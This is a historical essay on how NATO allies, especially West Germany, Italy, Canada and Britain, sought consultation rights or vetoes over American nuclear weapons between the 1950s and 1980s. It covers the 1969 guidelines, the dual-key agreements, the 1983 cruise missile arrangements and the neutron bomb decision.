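None of this settled what the allies would do in a crisis. In the summer of 1968 NATO's staff sent the member governments a questionnaire at the request of Manlio Brosio, the secretary general. The staff asked who would make the final decision, and whether a member government could start consultation about selective use or only a commander such as SACEUR could. They also asked whether the allies should try to reach a "convergency of judgment" on the timing, the place, and the type and number of weapons, who should pass that judgment to the nuclear powers, and whether a nuclear power would tell the others its final decision.

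The American government chose not to answer. When the ambassadors of the NPG countries met on 17 December 1968 to discuss the replies, the others largely agreed. They thought that requests to use nuclear weapons should go to the North Atlantic Council or the Defence Planning Committee, that governments should be able to express their views there, and that the secretary general should report the outcome to the nuclear powers. Canadian and British representatives suggested giving the Council a veto, and the Americans firmly opposed the idea. But the replies left the final decision with the nuclear power and did not make unanimity the aim.

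Rogers's memorandum, written six weeks later, explains why the Americans resisted, even though the allies were asking mostly for a procedure. After two years of inconclusive talks, most members of the NPG had been pressing for more detailed procedures. They wanted to be surer that every country, particularly the small ones, would have a voice, and to have something to show their parliaments and publics. American officials were unwilling to promise to consult only through the Council, because a communications failure could put it out of action in a crisis. They also feared that burdensome procedures would cast doubt on NATO's ability to respond in time. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, warned that "dragging our feet" could turn the matter into a fairly major political issue by May, and thought that accepting some general principles might defuse it.

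Brosio raised the subject with Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, in Washington in February 1969. He said NATO needed a plausible way, fixed in advance, for all its members, especially the smallest, to be heard in a crisis. Laird replied that the procedures in the questionnaire would lead to complex and unrealistic arrangements, whose preconditions could paralyse the American president. He added that Soviet leaders might then question whether NATO could act in wartime and be tempted to test it.

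Laird was right to worry about delay, as the 1975 exercise showed, but his argument about Soviet perceptions is weaker. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London station an account of how NATO would consult on nuclear use, and *No Annihilation Without Representation* judges the KGB's knowledge of the procedure mostly accurate. The KGB counted nuclear consultations among the signs that NATO was preparing to attack, and its officers do not seem to have thought that consultation would stop NATO from firing. However, this evidence dates from fourteen years after Laird's remark, and NATO had never adopted the rigid procedures he was warning against.

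American officials also had a reason that Laird did not give Brosio. A May 1969 memorandum to Nixon considered letting SACEUR make informal requests to the United States, or discuss the use of nuclear weapons with American officials before making any request. Some or all of the other allies might not know he was considering it. The officials also thought they did not have to consult NATO about a formal request until they had tentatively decided to grant it. Because SACEUR was an American, the whole discussion could have stayed among Americans until the president was inclined to say yes. The Germans had asked in 1967 to be told of a request as soon as SACEUR made one.

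The Americans eventually answered one of Brosio's questions in May 1974, when Rumsfeld told the NPG ambassadors that consultation did not aim at a collective view and that trying to reach one could impede the process. *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls Rumsfeld the defence secretary, but he was the American ambassador to NATO at the time and became defence secretary in 1975. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX* lists him as ambassador in 1973, and a State Department list of officials shows that David Bruce took over only in December 1974. The error makes little difference to the statement's importance, since an ambassador speaks for his government.

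The Germans had other reasons to doubt their place in American consultations. In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to consult each other urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear conflict. Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, said many German officials thought this obliged the nuclear powers to consult before using nuclear weapons and would therefore undermine flexible response. The Americans had shown the text in advance to the British but not to all of the allies. Afterwards they assured the allies that the promise to consult them still held and that the agreement would not bind anyone once a war had started. According to the Defense Department's official history, the allies were also suspicious of the talks on limiting strategic arms, because they neglected the shorter-range weapons that most threatened Western Europe.

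### What the procedure became

In practice the Germans probably would have received more notice than the memorandum of 1969 implied. In NATO's 1975 exercise the commanders sent the Defence Planning Committee warning messages before their requests for release, to give governments more time to think. The committee discussed the requests, and the secretary general passed its views to the nuclear powers. By 1982 General Bernard Rogers, then SACEUR, was describing a series of three messages, beginning with an early notification intended to "get the political authorities thinking". He said he would send the request itself simultaneously to NATO headquarters, all the allied defence ministers and the two nuclear powers. If he had done so in a war, the German defence minister would have learned of a request as soon as the Americans did. A British document of 1983 assumed that while NATO was consulting,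 the prime minister would be talking to the president and the German chancellor.

These accounts come from officers and officials describing a plan that the exercises tested poorly. After the 1975 exercise, the German ambassador complained that his government had taken part at a high level and other governments had not, and he doubted that the exercise had been much use. The requests might not have been a neutral basis for advice either. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed staff officers working on how to make the military situation look desperate enough for senior leaders to approve a strike.

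According to Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, the allies established written procedures in 1986, when they finished a set of guidelines on nuclear use, eighteen years after Brosio's questionnaire. The U.S. president and the British prime minister still had the final decision, and Kamp thinks that European ideas of majority voting or vetoes never had a chance.

### Why the Germans did not want a veto for everyone

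West German officials expected a nuclear war to be fought on their own territory, yet they saw two problems with requiring every NATO member's consent before nuclear weapons were used. They conceded that giving more countries a veto would weaken deterrence, and they thought a slow decision could mean more destruction in Germany.

The second problem was timing. SACEUR would ask for selective release when his conventional forces were failing to hold the Warsaw Pact armies, and by then those armies would probably be on West German territory. While fourteen governments deliberated, the front would move west through more German towns. NATO might then need more weapons to stop the advance than at the start, and it would fire them deeper inside the country. Rogers described this to Nixon as a dilemma. Early use would limit the loss of territory and might avoid larger strikes later, but such a serious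 decision needed a good deal of time.

The Germans chose speed over a long multilateral discussion, so they saw advantages in leaving the decision in Washington. This is consistent with their 1967 proposals, which would have required the consent of only one more government, their own, and only for weapons that German units fired. The Germans would therefore have controlled any delay.

A general veto might also have troubled the allies more than it encouraged the Soviet Union. Lutsch (2016), in *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, quotes Denis Healey, the British defence secretary of the late 1960s, as saying that it took 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. On Healey's figures, the 23 per cent chance of unanimous consent in the earlier example is more than four times what deterrence required but far too low to reassure the allies.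 Lutsch warns against taking the remark at face value, since it makes the non-nuclear allies look ignorant and almost eager for nuclear war. The Germans had a better reason to want a high probability than Healey's remark suggests, because they would have suffered first if deterrence failed.

### The 1969 guidelines on first use

The most substantial thing the allies got from the NPG was a text on when and why NATO might use nuclear weapons first. After two years of preparatory studies, the ministers met in Bonn on 11 October 1968 and invited Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines for NATO's military authorities on the initial use of tactical nuclear weapons. West Germany got this role although it had no nuclear weapons and had recently lost its bid for part-ownership of some.

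The studies had already changed what the Germans thought. In 1968 the NPG concluded that first use "is not necessarily in NATO's interest", though nobody wanted to renounce it publicly. According to Rogers, no study had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its weapons in Europe without destroying most of the continent. The ministers also examined atomic demolition munitions, small nuclear charges that would block mountain passes and other routes near the border. Some allied governments thought these were less provocative than other nuclear weapons, because NATO would set them off only on its own territory. They wanted a way to use them quickly, perhaps by giving commanders authority in advance, which the Americans refused. The Germans had become noticeably less enthusiastic about the munitions after examining how much of Germany they might destroy.

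British and German officials began drafting the guidelines in November 1968, aiming to have a text ready for the ministers' meeting in London the following May. By January they still disagreed or were undecided about whether the guidelines should cover advance authority for commanders and possible limits on explosive yield and fallout based on where NATO would use the weapons. The question of limits mattered a great deal to West Germany, which expected the weapons to be used on its soil.

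The American government asked Britain and West Germany to keep in touch with it as they worked, because it wanted to avoid a divisive quarrel over strategy and to make the drafts realistic about the risks without undermining confidence in the deterrent. Rogers expected Britain, as a nuclear power off the continent, and West Germany, as a non-nuclear country on it, to compromise near the middle. He thought any remaining differences with the Americans would mostly be matters of degree.

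NATO adopted the result in November 1969 as the Provisional Political Guidelines. They treated initial nuclear use mainly as a signal of resolve, meant to make the attacker reconsider and stop. This was closer to what most European governments wanted than to the view of many American officers, who, according to Kamp, saw nuclear weapons as a means of changing the course of a battle. The guidelines covered only initial use, so they left open what NATO would do if the enemy kept coming. The allies did not agree on guidelines that also covered further use until 1986. Kamp writes that these mainly reflected the European preference for using nuclear weapons as a political signal.

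The guidelines did not oblige a president to follow them in a war. They were valuable to the Germans because they were finished before any war began. Consultation during a war might be hurried or might not happen at all, so the guidelines were the one part of the process that German officials could be certain of having influenced. If a request for release did reach the chancellor, he could also judge it by criteria his own government had helped to write.

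Healey put a similar argument to the NPG in 1969. He said that historians might one day wonder why front-line countries had appeared willing to leave vital decisions about their defence to those furthest from the battle. He thought they would be willing to keep doing so if those without nuclear weapons could "think the problem through in advance during peacetime" and agree in principle on what to do in an emergency.

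Lutsch argues that no ally could have complete confidence in American protection, and quotes James Schlesinger's remark that the likelihood of an American nuclear response was certainly not 100 per cent. In his account, the allies were reassured by working through the hard cases together until they had a common doctrine. This exposed disagreements, but the governments learned about each other's interests and saw that they could reach a compromise. He calls the 1969 guidelines a core component of European confidence in American protection, particularly in West Germany.

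This probably explains a good deal of German behaviour after 1969, but the evidence is thinner than Lutsch's confidence suggests. Healey is the only minister he quotes on why the front-line countries accepted the arrangement. Healey came from a country with its own nuclear weapons, was speaking in favour of guidelines his government was helping to write, and was predicting what would keep those countries content. Lutsch was writing to persuade NATO governments to consult more before their 2016 summit. The German request for reassurance in 1972 counts against the strongest version of Lutsch's argument, because the Germans still wanted a say in the decision almost three years after the guidelines they had helped to write.

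West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same month that NATO adopted the guidelines, though the timing had more to do with the change of government. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers reported the Germans' fear that the treaty might outlast NATO, leaving them without the American guarantee at a time when they could not develop an effective deterrent of their own. Joint planning could not settle this fear. Rogers asked Nixon to approve a statement reaffirming NATO to accompany the German signature.

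### The British and French pledges

The Germans also sought promises from the two European countries whose nuclear weapons might explode in Germany. Britain stored some of its weapons there. Under a separate 1971 agreement with West Germany, the prime minister had to "consult directly with" the chancellor before releasing them, but did not need the chancellor's consent. Any release also had to follow NATO's agreed strategy and political guidelines, and SACEUR would command the weapons.

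This was a firmer promise than the one NATO had made at Athens, because it named the two people who would talk and applied even if circumstances ruled out consultation within NATO. But the British gave up little by making it. Few people in NATO thought that Britain would use nuclear weapons on the alliance's behalf without American approval, so the chancellor would probably have been talking to the president about the same strike anyway. The agreement added a second way for a German objection to reach the Americans, through the prime minister, whom they had also promised to consult.

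Neither the 1969 guidelines nor the promise of special weight covered French weapons, because France was outside the NPG. In 1974 France deployed the Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile. If Soviet forces were advancing on France, the French would probably have fired Plutons at them while they were still in West Germany. So an ally could have launched nuclear strikes on West German territory without any duty to tell the chancellor first.

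For more than a decade, the Germans asked the French without success for consultation arrangements like those they had with the United States and Britain. Their persistence is some of the best evidence that they valued consultation for itself, because they already knew from the American and British agreements how little it bound a nuclear power. Their persistence does not show that they would have preferred consultation to a veto, which the French were even less likely to give them.

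In February 1986 President François Mitterrand finally pledged to consult the Germans about using French tactical nuclear weapons against targets on German territory. France still wanted no limit on its freedom to decide alone, and by the end of the Cold War the two governments had not worked out how the consultation would work.

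## Allies that sought or declined a formal veto

In 1967 West Germany asked for the power to hold back its own forces and received a promise of consultation. A few years earlier, Italy and Canada had asked for a veto over American warheads on their soil, and the American government had agreed in writing. Britain had an older understanding that any use of American bases on its territory would be a joint decision. In 1983 its ministers considered also asking for a second key on American missiles, but decided against it. Norway asked for a guarantee in 1960 and did not get one.

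### Italy

When the United States proposed putting Jupiter missiles in Italy in the late 1950s, the Italian government asked for the right to authorise their use. It got this right for the Jupiters through a dual-key system. When it asked for the same right over all other American nuclear weapons in Italy, American officials tried to put it off. In July 1961 they suggested a sentence placing the weapons under SACEUR's procedures and NATO's approved plans. SACEUR was an American and the plans already existed, so Italy would have gained nothing. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the Italians were not satisfied and the Americans relented.

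Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?* quotes the text that the two governments settled in January 1962, alongside their agreement on storing the warheads. Under it, they would decide to use the weapons "only in agreement with" each other. This was stronger than anything West Germany won.

A second sentence made the promise less clear by adding that the two governments would give their agreement in light of circumstances at the time and their duty under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits members to help an ally under attack. If the Italians had hesitated during a Soviet invasion of West Germany, an American president could have pointed to that sentence. They could have replied that Article 5 lets each member take whatever action it thinks necessary, but they would have had little time to argue.

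The Jupiters, the only weapons in Italy with two physical keys, left in 1963, about a year after Italy won a veto over all the nuclear weapons there. After that, Italy could not physically block a launch. It could still give orders to its own pilots and gunners, but for weapons held by American units it had only the written agreement. The difference still matters because, Majnemer reports, Italian aircraft would deliver the estimated 10 to 15 American bombs at Ghedi air base, while American aircraft would deliver the 20 to 30 at Aviano.

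The Italians attached great political importance to the agreement and bargained hard for it. This is a little surprising, because Hughes judged in 1966 that they mainly wanted to belong to NATO's important bodies. One explanation is that by then they already had the assurance they wanted. The State Department survey that rated Italy as relatively satisfied came seventeen months after the agreement. By March 1983, however, the Italians were pressing for some form of dual control over the new American cruise missiles due to arrive in their country, which suggests that they did not think the 1962 text was enough.

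### Canada

In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would rely on its capacity to retaliate instantly, "at places of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, wondered whether "our" included the allies and suggested the slogan "no annihilation without consultation". He wanted decisions to be collective without delaying action in an emergency, but he did not explain how to achieve both.

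In January 1963 Pearson was leader of the opposition, and Canadians were arguing over whether to accept American warheads. He told them that under a sharing agreement the Americans would have a finger on the trigger, but "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". His argument that negative control was enough for Canada was meant to make the weapons acceptable to voters who distrusted them. Pearson became prime minister that year and pushed for joint authorisation in the agreement on storing the warheads.

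Pearson insisted on dual control despite the Canadian military's objections. The warheads in Canada were for shooting down Soviet bombers, and the officers thought dual control suited offensive weapons better. A country could use air-defence weapons only when enemy aircraft were overhead, and there would be no time to ask two governments. Air defence over Canada was also unlikely to drag the country into somebody else's war, so the usual reason for wanting dual control was weaker.

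The 1963 agreement called for the American and Canadian governments to consult before releasing the warheads "where practical", and it allowed use only "when authorized by both Governments". The words "where practical" left an obvious loophole in the consultation requirement, but the authorisation requirement had none. In 1965 the governments exchanged notes on how authorisation would work that listed emergencies in which the commander of NORAD, their joint air-defence command, could act without Canadian approval. These emergencies included a Soviet attack on North America and an attack on another NATO ally.

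These exceptions covered nearly every situation in which anyone would have wanted to shoot down Soviet bombers over Canada. The veto therefore applied mainly in ambiguous cases, when NORAD had detected aircraft but no attack had begun. It still had some value then, because a false alarm could have led to nuclear explosions over Canadian territory. But it was a much narrower right than Pearson had implied with his image of the safety catch.

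The exceptions do not seem to have been only an American demand. In talks about American bombers in the early 1950s, Canadian officials were already willing to promise that the Americans did not have to consult or even notify them if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member. They had strong reservations about promising this for attacks on American forces elsewhere. The emergency exceptions of 1965 made the same distinction. Canada wanted a say over wars it might otherwise be dragged into, and was fairly relaxed about wars it would be fighting from the start.

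### Britain's joint decision

Britain had its own nuclear weapons, so its views are imperfect evidence of what non-nuclear allies wanted. But it also hosted American weapons, and its private discussion of a second key is the best documented of any ally's.

Britain's strongest agreement with the United States on using nuclear weapons was its first, made at Quebec in 1943, in which each government promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without the other's consent. Britain gave up that right in 1948, the year American bombers returned to British airfields during the Berlin blockade. In 1951 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, reached a narrower understanding with President Truman that covered only American bases in Britain. Under this understanding, made public in a communiqué of January 1952, the use of the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision in light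 of the circumstances at the time.

Members of Parliament complained in the late 1950s that this was vague, and the British government asked for more detail. The result was the Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958, which takes its name from the two officials who signed it, Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) has the text, with some passages deleted. It provided that the president and the prime minister would "speak personally with each other" before committing three kinds of force to an attack:

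- British medium bombers carrying American weapons
- the Thor missiles that Britain was about to receive
- the bombers of the American Strategic Air Command in Britain

The procedures distinguished between strategic warning, when intelligence suggested that an attack was coming, and tactical warning, when an attack had already started. According to an *Aide Memoire* from the preparations for the agreement, radar might leave as little as forty minutes to decide. After a tactical warning, the American commander could therefore send his alert bombers towards their targets at once, but they could not pass a set line without further orders, so the decision stayed with the two leaders.

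The agreement also preserved the Americans' right to withdraw their air force units from Britain and send them elsewhere. A prime minister could stop an attack from British airfields by refusing consent, but the president could fly the same bombers to another country and order the attack from there. So the joint decision let Britain prevent a nuclear strike from its own territory, but not one from elsewhere. In 1965 the two governments extended the understanding to American missile submarines, but only while they were in British waters.

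Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, points out that Murphy–Dean was also only an understanding, not a binding agreement, since a joint decision would depend on the circumstances at the time. The Thor missiles were the exception, because Britain owned them and they had a dual key. They left Britain in 1963, the same year the Jupiters left Italy.

### The case for a second key

The question of a veto came up again in December 1979, when NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe, with 464 cruise missiles in five countries and 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Britain was to take 160 of the cruise missiles, which the Americans would own and operate. Critics asked why a British officer had held a key to the Thor missiles but would not hold one to these.

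Many of the critics did not oppose nuclear weapons. William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who still supported the 1979 decision, opened a House of Commons debate on 7 February 1983 (Hansard 1983). He asked for a system that required both leaders' decisions before anyone could launch a missile or arm a warhead. Each country would send its decision separately, and its own personnel would carry it out at the missile. He noted that the public texts referred to the use of "bases", while the Thor agreement had referred to the decision to launch. He asked the armed forces minister, Peter Blaker, whether the joint decision also covered launching and arming. Blaker would not go into detail, because no government since 1952 had done so.

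David Penhaligon, a Liberal, raised the possibility that a maverick president could fire the missiles whatever the British government did. He wanted the prime minister to have a "physical 'No'". He did not doubt the need for nuclear weapons in all circumstances, and said he might vote for the missiles if they had a dual key.

Alan Clark, a Conservative, made the most careful version of the argument on 1 March, again according to Hansard. He said that the word "arrangements", on which ministers relied, was much less precise than a treaty. Britain might be able to obstruct a base, as it could once have blocked a runway, but the missiles would leave their bases early in a crisis, and an agreement about using the bases would then not help much. He asked what would stop a president from cancelling the understanding by telephone once the missiles had dispersed. He thought any country, including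 the United States, would break a promise if the lives of enough of its own people depended on it.

Blaker replied that the joint decision would still apply to missiles away from their bases. That answered the question about the wording. It did not answer the one about a president who broke his word, a case in which a key would still work.

### What a key would have cost

The British government said publicly that it was satisfied with the existing arrangements and that a dual key would be expensive. The Americans had offered the missiles to all the host countries on a dual-key basis in 1979, but the hosts would have had to buy the missiles and launchers and supply the crews, as allies had with every earlier dual-key system. In an answer on 21 February, recorded in Hansard, Blaker put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years for the 160 missiles, excluding pay for the crews, who would have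 numbered well over a thousand.

That comes to about £6 million a missile. Penhaligon thought it trivial beside the £10 billion the government was ready to spend on Trident, its new submarine-launched missile. Rodgers disputed that Britain would have to buy anything. He understood that the Americans would agree to a key if the British asked, and he pointed out the crews could be mixed. Blaker admitted that the government had not asked whether the 1979 terms still applied. When Clark asked in March if the offer was still open, Blaker said the question did not arise, because the government was satisfied with what it had.

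So the £1 billion was the price of a missile force, and nobody had established what a key alone would cost. The £1 billion may well have been the main reason for turning down the offer in 1979, but it was not among the reasons ministers discussed in private in 1983.

### Why British ministers decided against it

Margaret Thatcher met four senior ministers and the chief of the defence staff on 8 March 1983. The minutes, the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), show they worried more about how the Americans and the other allies would react than about money.

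British ministers thought that asking for a key would change the apparent purpose of the missiles. European governments had wanted the missiles to tie the American deterrent to Europe and so ease the old fear of abandonment. A request for a key would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the Americans rather than make sure that they would fight. It would also look like a loss of confidence, and the ministers feared the effect on American cooperation over Trident, a concern that non-nuclear allies did not have.

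The ministers also expected other countries to follow. The Americans had already told British officials that the more attention Britain's special arrangements received, the more other allies would want them, and that Italy was pressing for dual control. The ministers believed, however, that West German domestic politics ruled out even an indirect share in control over a weapon that could strike the Soviet Union. German forces already operated some shorter-range weapons under dual-key arrangements, but a German key to a missile that could reach Soviet territory would have looked much like the German finger on the trigger that Soviet leaders had objected to in the 1960s.

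West Germany had agreed to take its missiles only if at least one other European country took them on similar terms. If Britain and Italy had keys and West Germany could not have them, the German government would have had to defend a weaker position than theirs, and it might have refused the missiles altogether. The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, had this kind of outcome in mind when he warned Thatcher that any hint of second thoughts "could put at risk the whole enterprise" (*Pym minute to MT*). This is a British account of German politics, but the German government's caution about the MLF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes it believable.

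The ministers also argued that a dual-key missile would deter less than a single-key one, but this was the weakest of their reasons. Giving each host a veto over the missiles on its own soil is very different from the unanimity rule that the Americans had always resisted. If Britain had refused consent, 412 of the 572 new missiles would still have been available. If all five host countries had held keys, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that all five would refuse would have been one in 100,000. In a real crisis the governments would have influenced one another, so the chance would have been higher, but with the same 90 per cent chance for each host it could not have exceeded 10 per cent.

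They also noted that a president who thought Britain might refuse could use many other weapons under sole American control, and that he was unlikely to choose the British-based missiles for a first strike. They meant this as a reason Britain did not need a key, but it equally implies that a key would have done the deterrent little harm.

Other weapons were available, but that also doesn't address Penhaligon and Clark's worry about launches from British soil. A Soviet commander would have had more reason to strike Britain if the missiles had come from there. Majnemer notes that an enemy might retaliate against a host country even if its government had never approved the attack. A host government could therefore reasonably want the power to prevent launches from its territory. The stronger argument against the key was political, that asking for it might have lost NATO the missiles.

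### The text of May 1983 and the practical veto

The ministers relied partly on trust, but they also wanted the revised Murphy–Dean agreement to require a joint decision before the missiles left their bases, as well as before anyone fired them. American negotiators objected. They held that political leaders should decide whether to fire a weapon, but that the military commander should decide whether to move it so that it would survive an attack. The same principle already allowed American aircraft to take off in an emergency.

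At their next meeting, on 28 March, the ministers accepted that SACEUR could disperse the missiles in an emergency. The UK Cabinet minutes record that Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, suggested that the British officer with the missiles and the ministry's police at the bases should report any order to disperse at once, so that the government would have a chance to get it changed. The Americans were not to know about these instructions. The ministers also told their negotiators not to rule out a request for a key, in case pressure at home forced them to make one.

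On 12 May Thatcher gave Parliament a clearer public promise. Her written answer in Hansard said that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement, and that this applied to cruise missiles on or off their bases. The two governments signed the secret agreement five days later. Its only provision on dispersal was that NATO's agreed procedures would apply, so the British did not get the specific wording they had wanted.

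They had also hoped President Reagan would say publicly that no president would authorise the use of weapons based in Britain without the prime minister's consent. Burr (2021), in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, quotes what he said on 26 May. Reagan did not think either government would act independently of the other, and added, "This constitutes a sort of veto power, doesn't it?" He then said the United States would never act unilaterally with any of its allies, which went well beyond what most allies had in writing. His remarks helped Thatcher, but were a looser commitment than her own.

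Britain could obstruct a launch in practice. The missiles were on mobile launchers, which would normally be driven to firing sites outside the base. That required the help of British personnel, who would guard the convoys and might make up two-thirds of the security force after Heseltine's planned increase. A 1985 US Senate report concluded that the need for the host's cooperation gave the host "an effective potential veto".

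This veto had gaps. Crews could fire the missiles from inside the base if necessary. According to Hansard, a government spokesman said in the House of Lords in March 1983 that the missiles could operate from almost any site with suitable terrain. SACEUR could also have ordered them out before the British government decided whether to stop them. To enforce a refusal after that, British guards would have had to physically prevent American crews from firing, in the middle of a war both countries were fighting. Clark estimated that Britain would need at least a brigade to guarantee control in this way, and thought a key would be cheaper and more effective.

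### Norway

In 1960 Norway asked for a guarantee of prior approval over nuclear use but did not get one. It did not allow American warheads on its soil in peacetime, so it had no stockpile agreement to bargain over. The 1968 promise of special weight did not give it a veto either.

| Country | Right sought | Right won | Physical means of enforcing it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Consent to the use of any American nuclear weapon in Italy | Agreement of both governments, January 1962 | Two keys on the Jupiters until 1963; afterwards, only orders to Italian pilots and gunners | None listed, but the text refers to the duty to help allies |
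| Canada | Joint authorisation | Authorisation by both governments, 1963 | Canadian crews on the air-defence weapons | From 1965, emergencies including a Soviet attack on North America or a NATO ally |
| Britain | Joint decision; in 1983 ministers considered a second key and rejected it | Joint decision by president and prime minister, detailed in 1958 and updated in 1983 | Two keys on the Thors until 1963; for cruise missiles, British guards and control of the roads | American forces could move elsewhere; SACEUR could disperse missiles in an emergency |
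| Norway | Guarantee of prior approval, 1960 | None | None | Not applicable |

### Denmark and the Netherlands

Some allies did not want a veto. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that taking part in decisions on nuclear use would bring considerable responsibility. If the public learned that Denmark could influence the decision, ministers would come under strong pressure to oppose using the weapons. A government without a say could tell its voters that the choice was America's. Pearson's argument left out the drawback the Danes had noticed, that a government able to block nuclear use must answer for allowing it.

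In 1965 the Dutch government fought its allies for a place in the small planning group of McNamara's committee, even though the seat carried no veto. The dispute ended with a drawing of lots, which Turkey won.

### Leverage and price

The allies that won a veto asked for it before they let the warheads in. Italy settled its veto together with the agreement on storing the weapons, and Canada put joint authorisation into its storage agreement. West Germany asked when American warheads were already on its soil, and did not get a veto. Norway had nothing to withhold from the Americans. The Americans seem to have granted a veto when they needed something that an ally could still refuse.

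The pattern rests on a few cases. According to Majnemer, the terms for several other host countries are still secret, so the Belgians, Dutch, Greeks or Turks may or may not have won similar rights. Besides timing, West Germany differed from Italy in that NATO expected to fight on German territory, so a German veto would have affected far more of NATO's plans.

Even so, these cases suggest that the allies wanted more than consultation. When Italy and Canada had the leverage, they demanded a right of consent. They then accepted one that they could not always enforce, and Canada's lapsed in the most likely kind of war. This makes more sense if much of the value lay in being able to tell their own people that the country had not signed away the decision. Pearson did so in his speech, and Thatcher in her answer to Parliament. Both governments were also relying on the Americans to keep their word.

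The 1979 offer of a dual key is closer to a real test, because the host countries turned down a stronger right. Blaker told the Commons that the other hosts had reached the same conclusion as Britain, but he was defending his own government's decision, and hosts that accepted would have had to pay for a missile force. Britain could also rely on the joint decision, so its refusal shows that it was content with a promise of consent, but is weak evidence about whether consultation alone would have been enough. The Belgian and Dutch refusals might be better evidence, depending on what their secret agreements contained. Italy turned down a key that it would have had to pay for, but less than four years later it was asking for some form of dual control over missiles that the Americans had bought.

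## Whether allied advice changed American decisions, 1962–1989

Most allies never won a right of consent, so the value of their place in the NPG depended on whether the Americans changed course after hearing them. Between 1976 and 1989 the Americans changed course several times, usually over which weapons to build for Europe or keep there. But in 1962, 1973, 1983 and 1986 they made decisions that mattered a great deal to the allies and informed them late or not at all.

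### A German paper in the NPG, 1976

In the mid-1970s some senior Pentagon officials wanted to take large numbers of nuclear warheads out of Europe and cover more targets with submarine missiles instead of aircraft based there. The West Germans objected because they thought weapons on German soil tied the United States to their defence, and they set out their case in a detailed paper to the NPG in June 1976.

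Four months later, in a paper attached to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt) to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1976), three senior State Department officials wrote that German resistance and their own department's intervention had blunted the Pentagon's plan for the moment. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had also insisted on keeping all the F-4 aircraft in West Germany when a newer fighter arrived, which showed the Germans that he knew they were worried.

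The committee had more influence in this case than in any other discussed here. The Germans could not have got their way by threatening to refuse American weapons, since they wanted the weapons to stay. But they were backing one American department against another, and the three officials belonged to the department that had won. The success was also temporary, because in 1979 the allies themselves agreed to the withdrawal of 1,000 older warheads.

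### The neutron bomb, 1977–1978

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that produced less blast and more radiation than others of its size. It was meant to stop Soviet tanks while doing less damage to the German towns around them. American officials had presented it to NATO in 1976 as part of a plan to modernise the Lance, a short-range missile. The Washington Post reported the programme in June 1977. President Carter had not known about it, and the public reaction surprised him.

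Carter at first leaned towards producing the neutron warhead. He promised to decide only after full consultation with the allies, according to The Press' *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978). Many allied governments did not want the warhead on their territory. ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, describes long talks with the Germans, Dutch and Danes that produced an initial plan to deploy the warheads in West Germany. In mid-March 1978 the Dutch parliament voted to keep them out of the Netherlands.

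On 7 April 1978, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter announced that he would defer production of the neutron bomb and that Soviet restraint would influence his final decision. The announcement angered the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had defended the weapon against much of his own party. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* quoted a French newspaper headline, "Carter gives in to Brezhnev". The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* argued that Carter's improvised decision-making raised doubts about NATO's consultative machinery.

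Historians disagree about whether the allies caused Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb. Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (2015) rejects the usual explanations, European resistance and Carter's moral qualms. It argues that Carter thought the weapon had little military use and might make a limited nuclear war more likely to spread. Viola's best evidence is that Carter quietly had the components made between 1978 and 1980, which suggests he did not find the weapon repugnant.

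European resistance may have contributed to President Carter's decision to defer neutron weapons in April 1978. That August he wrote to his national security adviser that he would produce and deploy them "if Europeans will commit to accept them". He wrote this four months after the deferral, so it may not describe his reasoning in April, but it suggests that the lack of a European commitment was still holding him back. *The Neutron Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that President Reagan produced the weapons from 1981 but kept them in storage.

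European reluctance therefore probably did much to keep the weapon out of Europe. But consultation failed Schmidt, whose government had come closest to accepting the warheads. European governments wanted the Americans to decide on production first, because it is easier to accept an ally's weapon than to ask for it, while Carter wanted the Europeans to commit first. Ten months of talks did not settle the order, and Carter then decided alone.

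### The missiles of 1979

In 1976 the Soviet Union was preparing to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could strike Western Europe but not the United States. The West Germans asked the NPG to review what they called the "Eurostrategic" balance. They feared that American and Soviet long-range weapons now cancelled each other out, so Soviet leaders might be able to blackmail Europe with weapons NATO could not match.

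The State Department wanted to prevent this. With Kissinger's approval, it planned for Defence Secretary Rumsfeld to tell the NPG in November 1976 that the Americans judged the balance as a whole and had no interest in talks about nuclear weapons in Europe. The three officials thought the Germans might be content with a "consultational" answer, as they had been in the 1960s.

Draber (2014), in *NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, treats Schmidt's public speech in London in October 1977 as the request to which the 1979 decision responded. That same month the Nuclear Planning Group turned one of its task forces into the High Level Group, under an American chairman, to study what NATO needed. By the spring of 1978 the group had agreed on a modest increase in longer-range weapons, but the Carter administration had not endorsed the increase. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track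 Decision*, concludes that the administration came to support it for political and diplomatic reasons.

A State Department briefing paper that Burr published gives those reasons. In August 1978 officials wrote that West Germany "may never be wholly satisfied with American nuclear guarantees" and had always needed periodic reassurance, some of it concrete. So more than a decade after the NPG's creation, these officials did not think that membership in it was enough to reassure West Germany.

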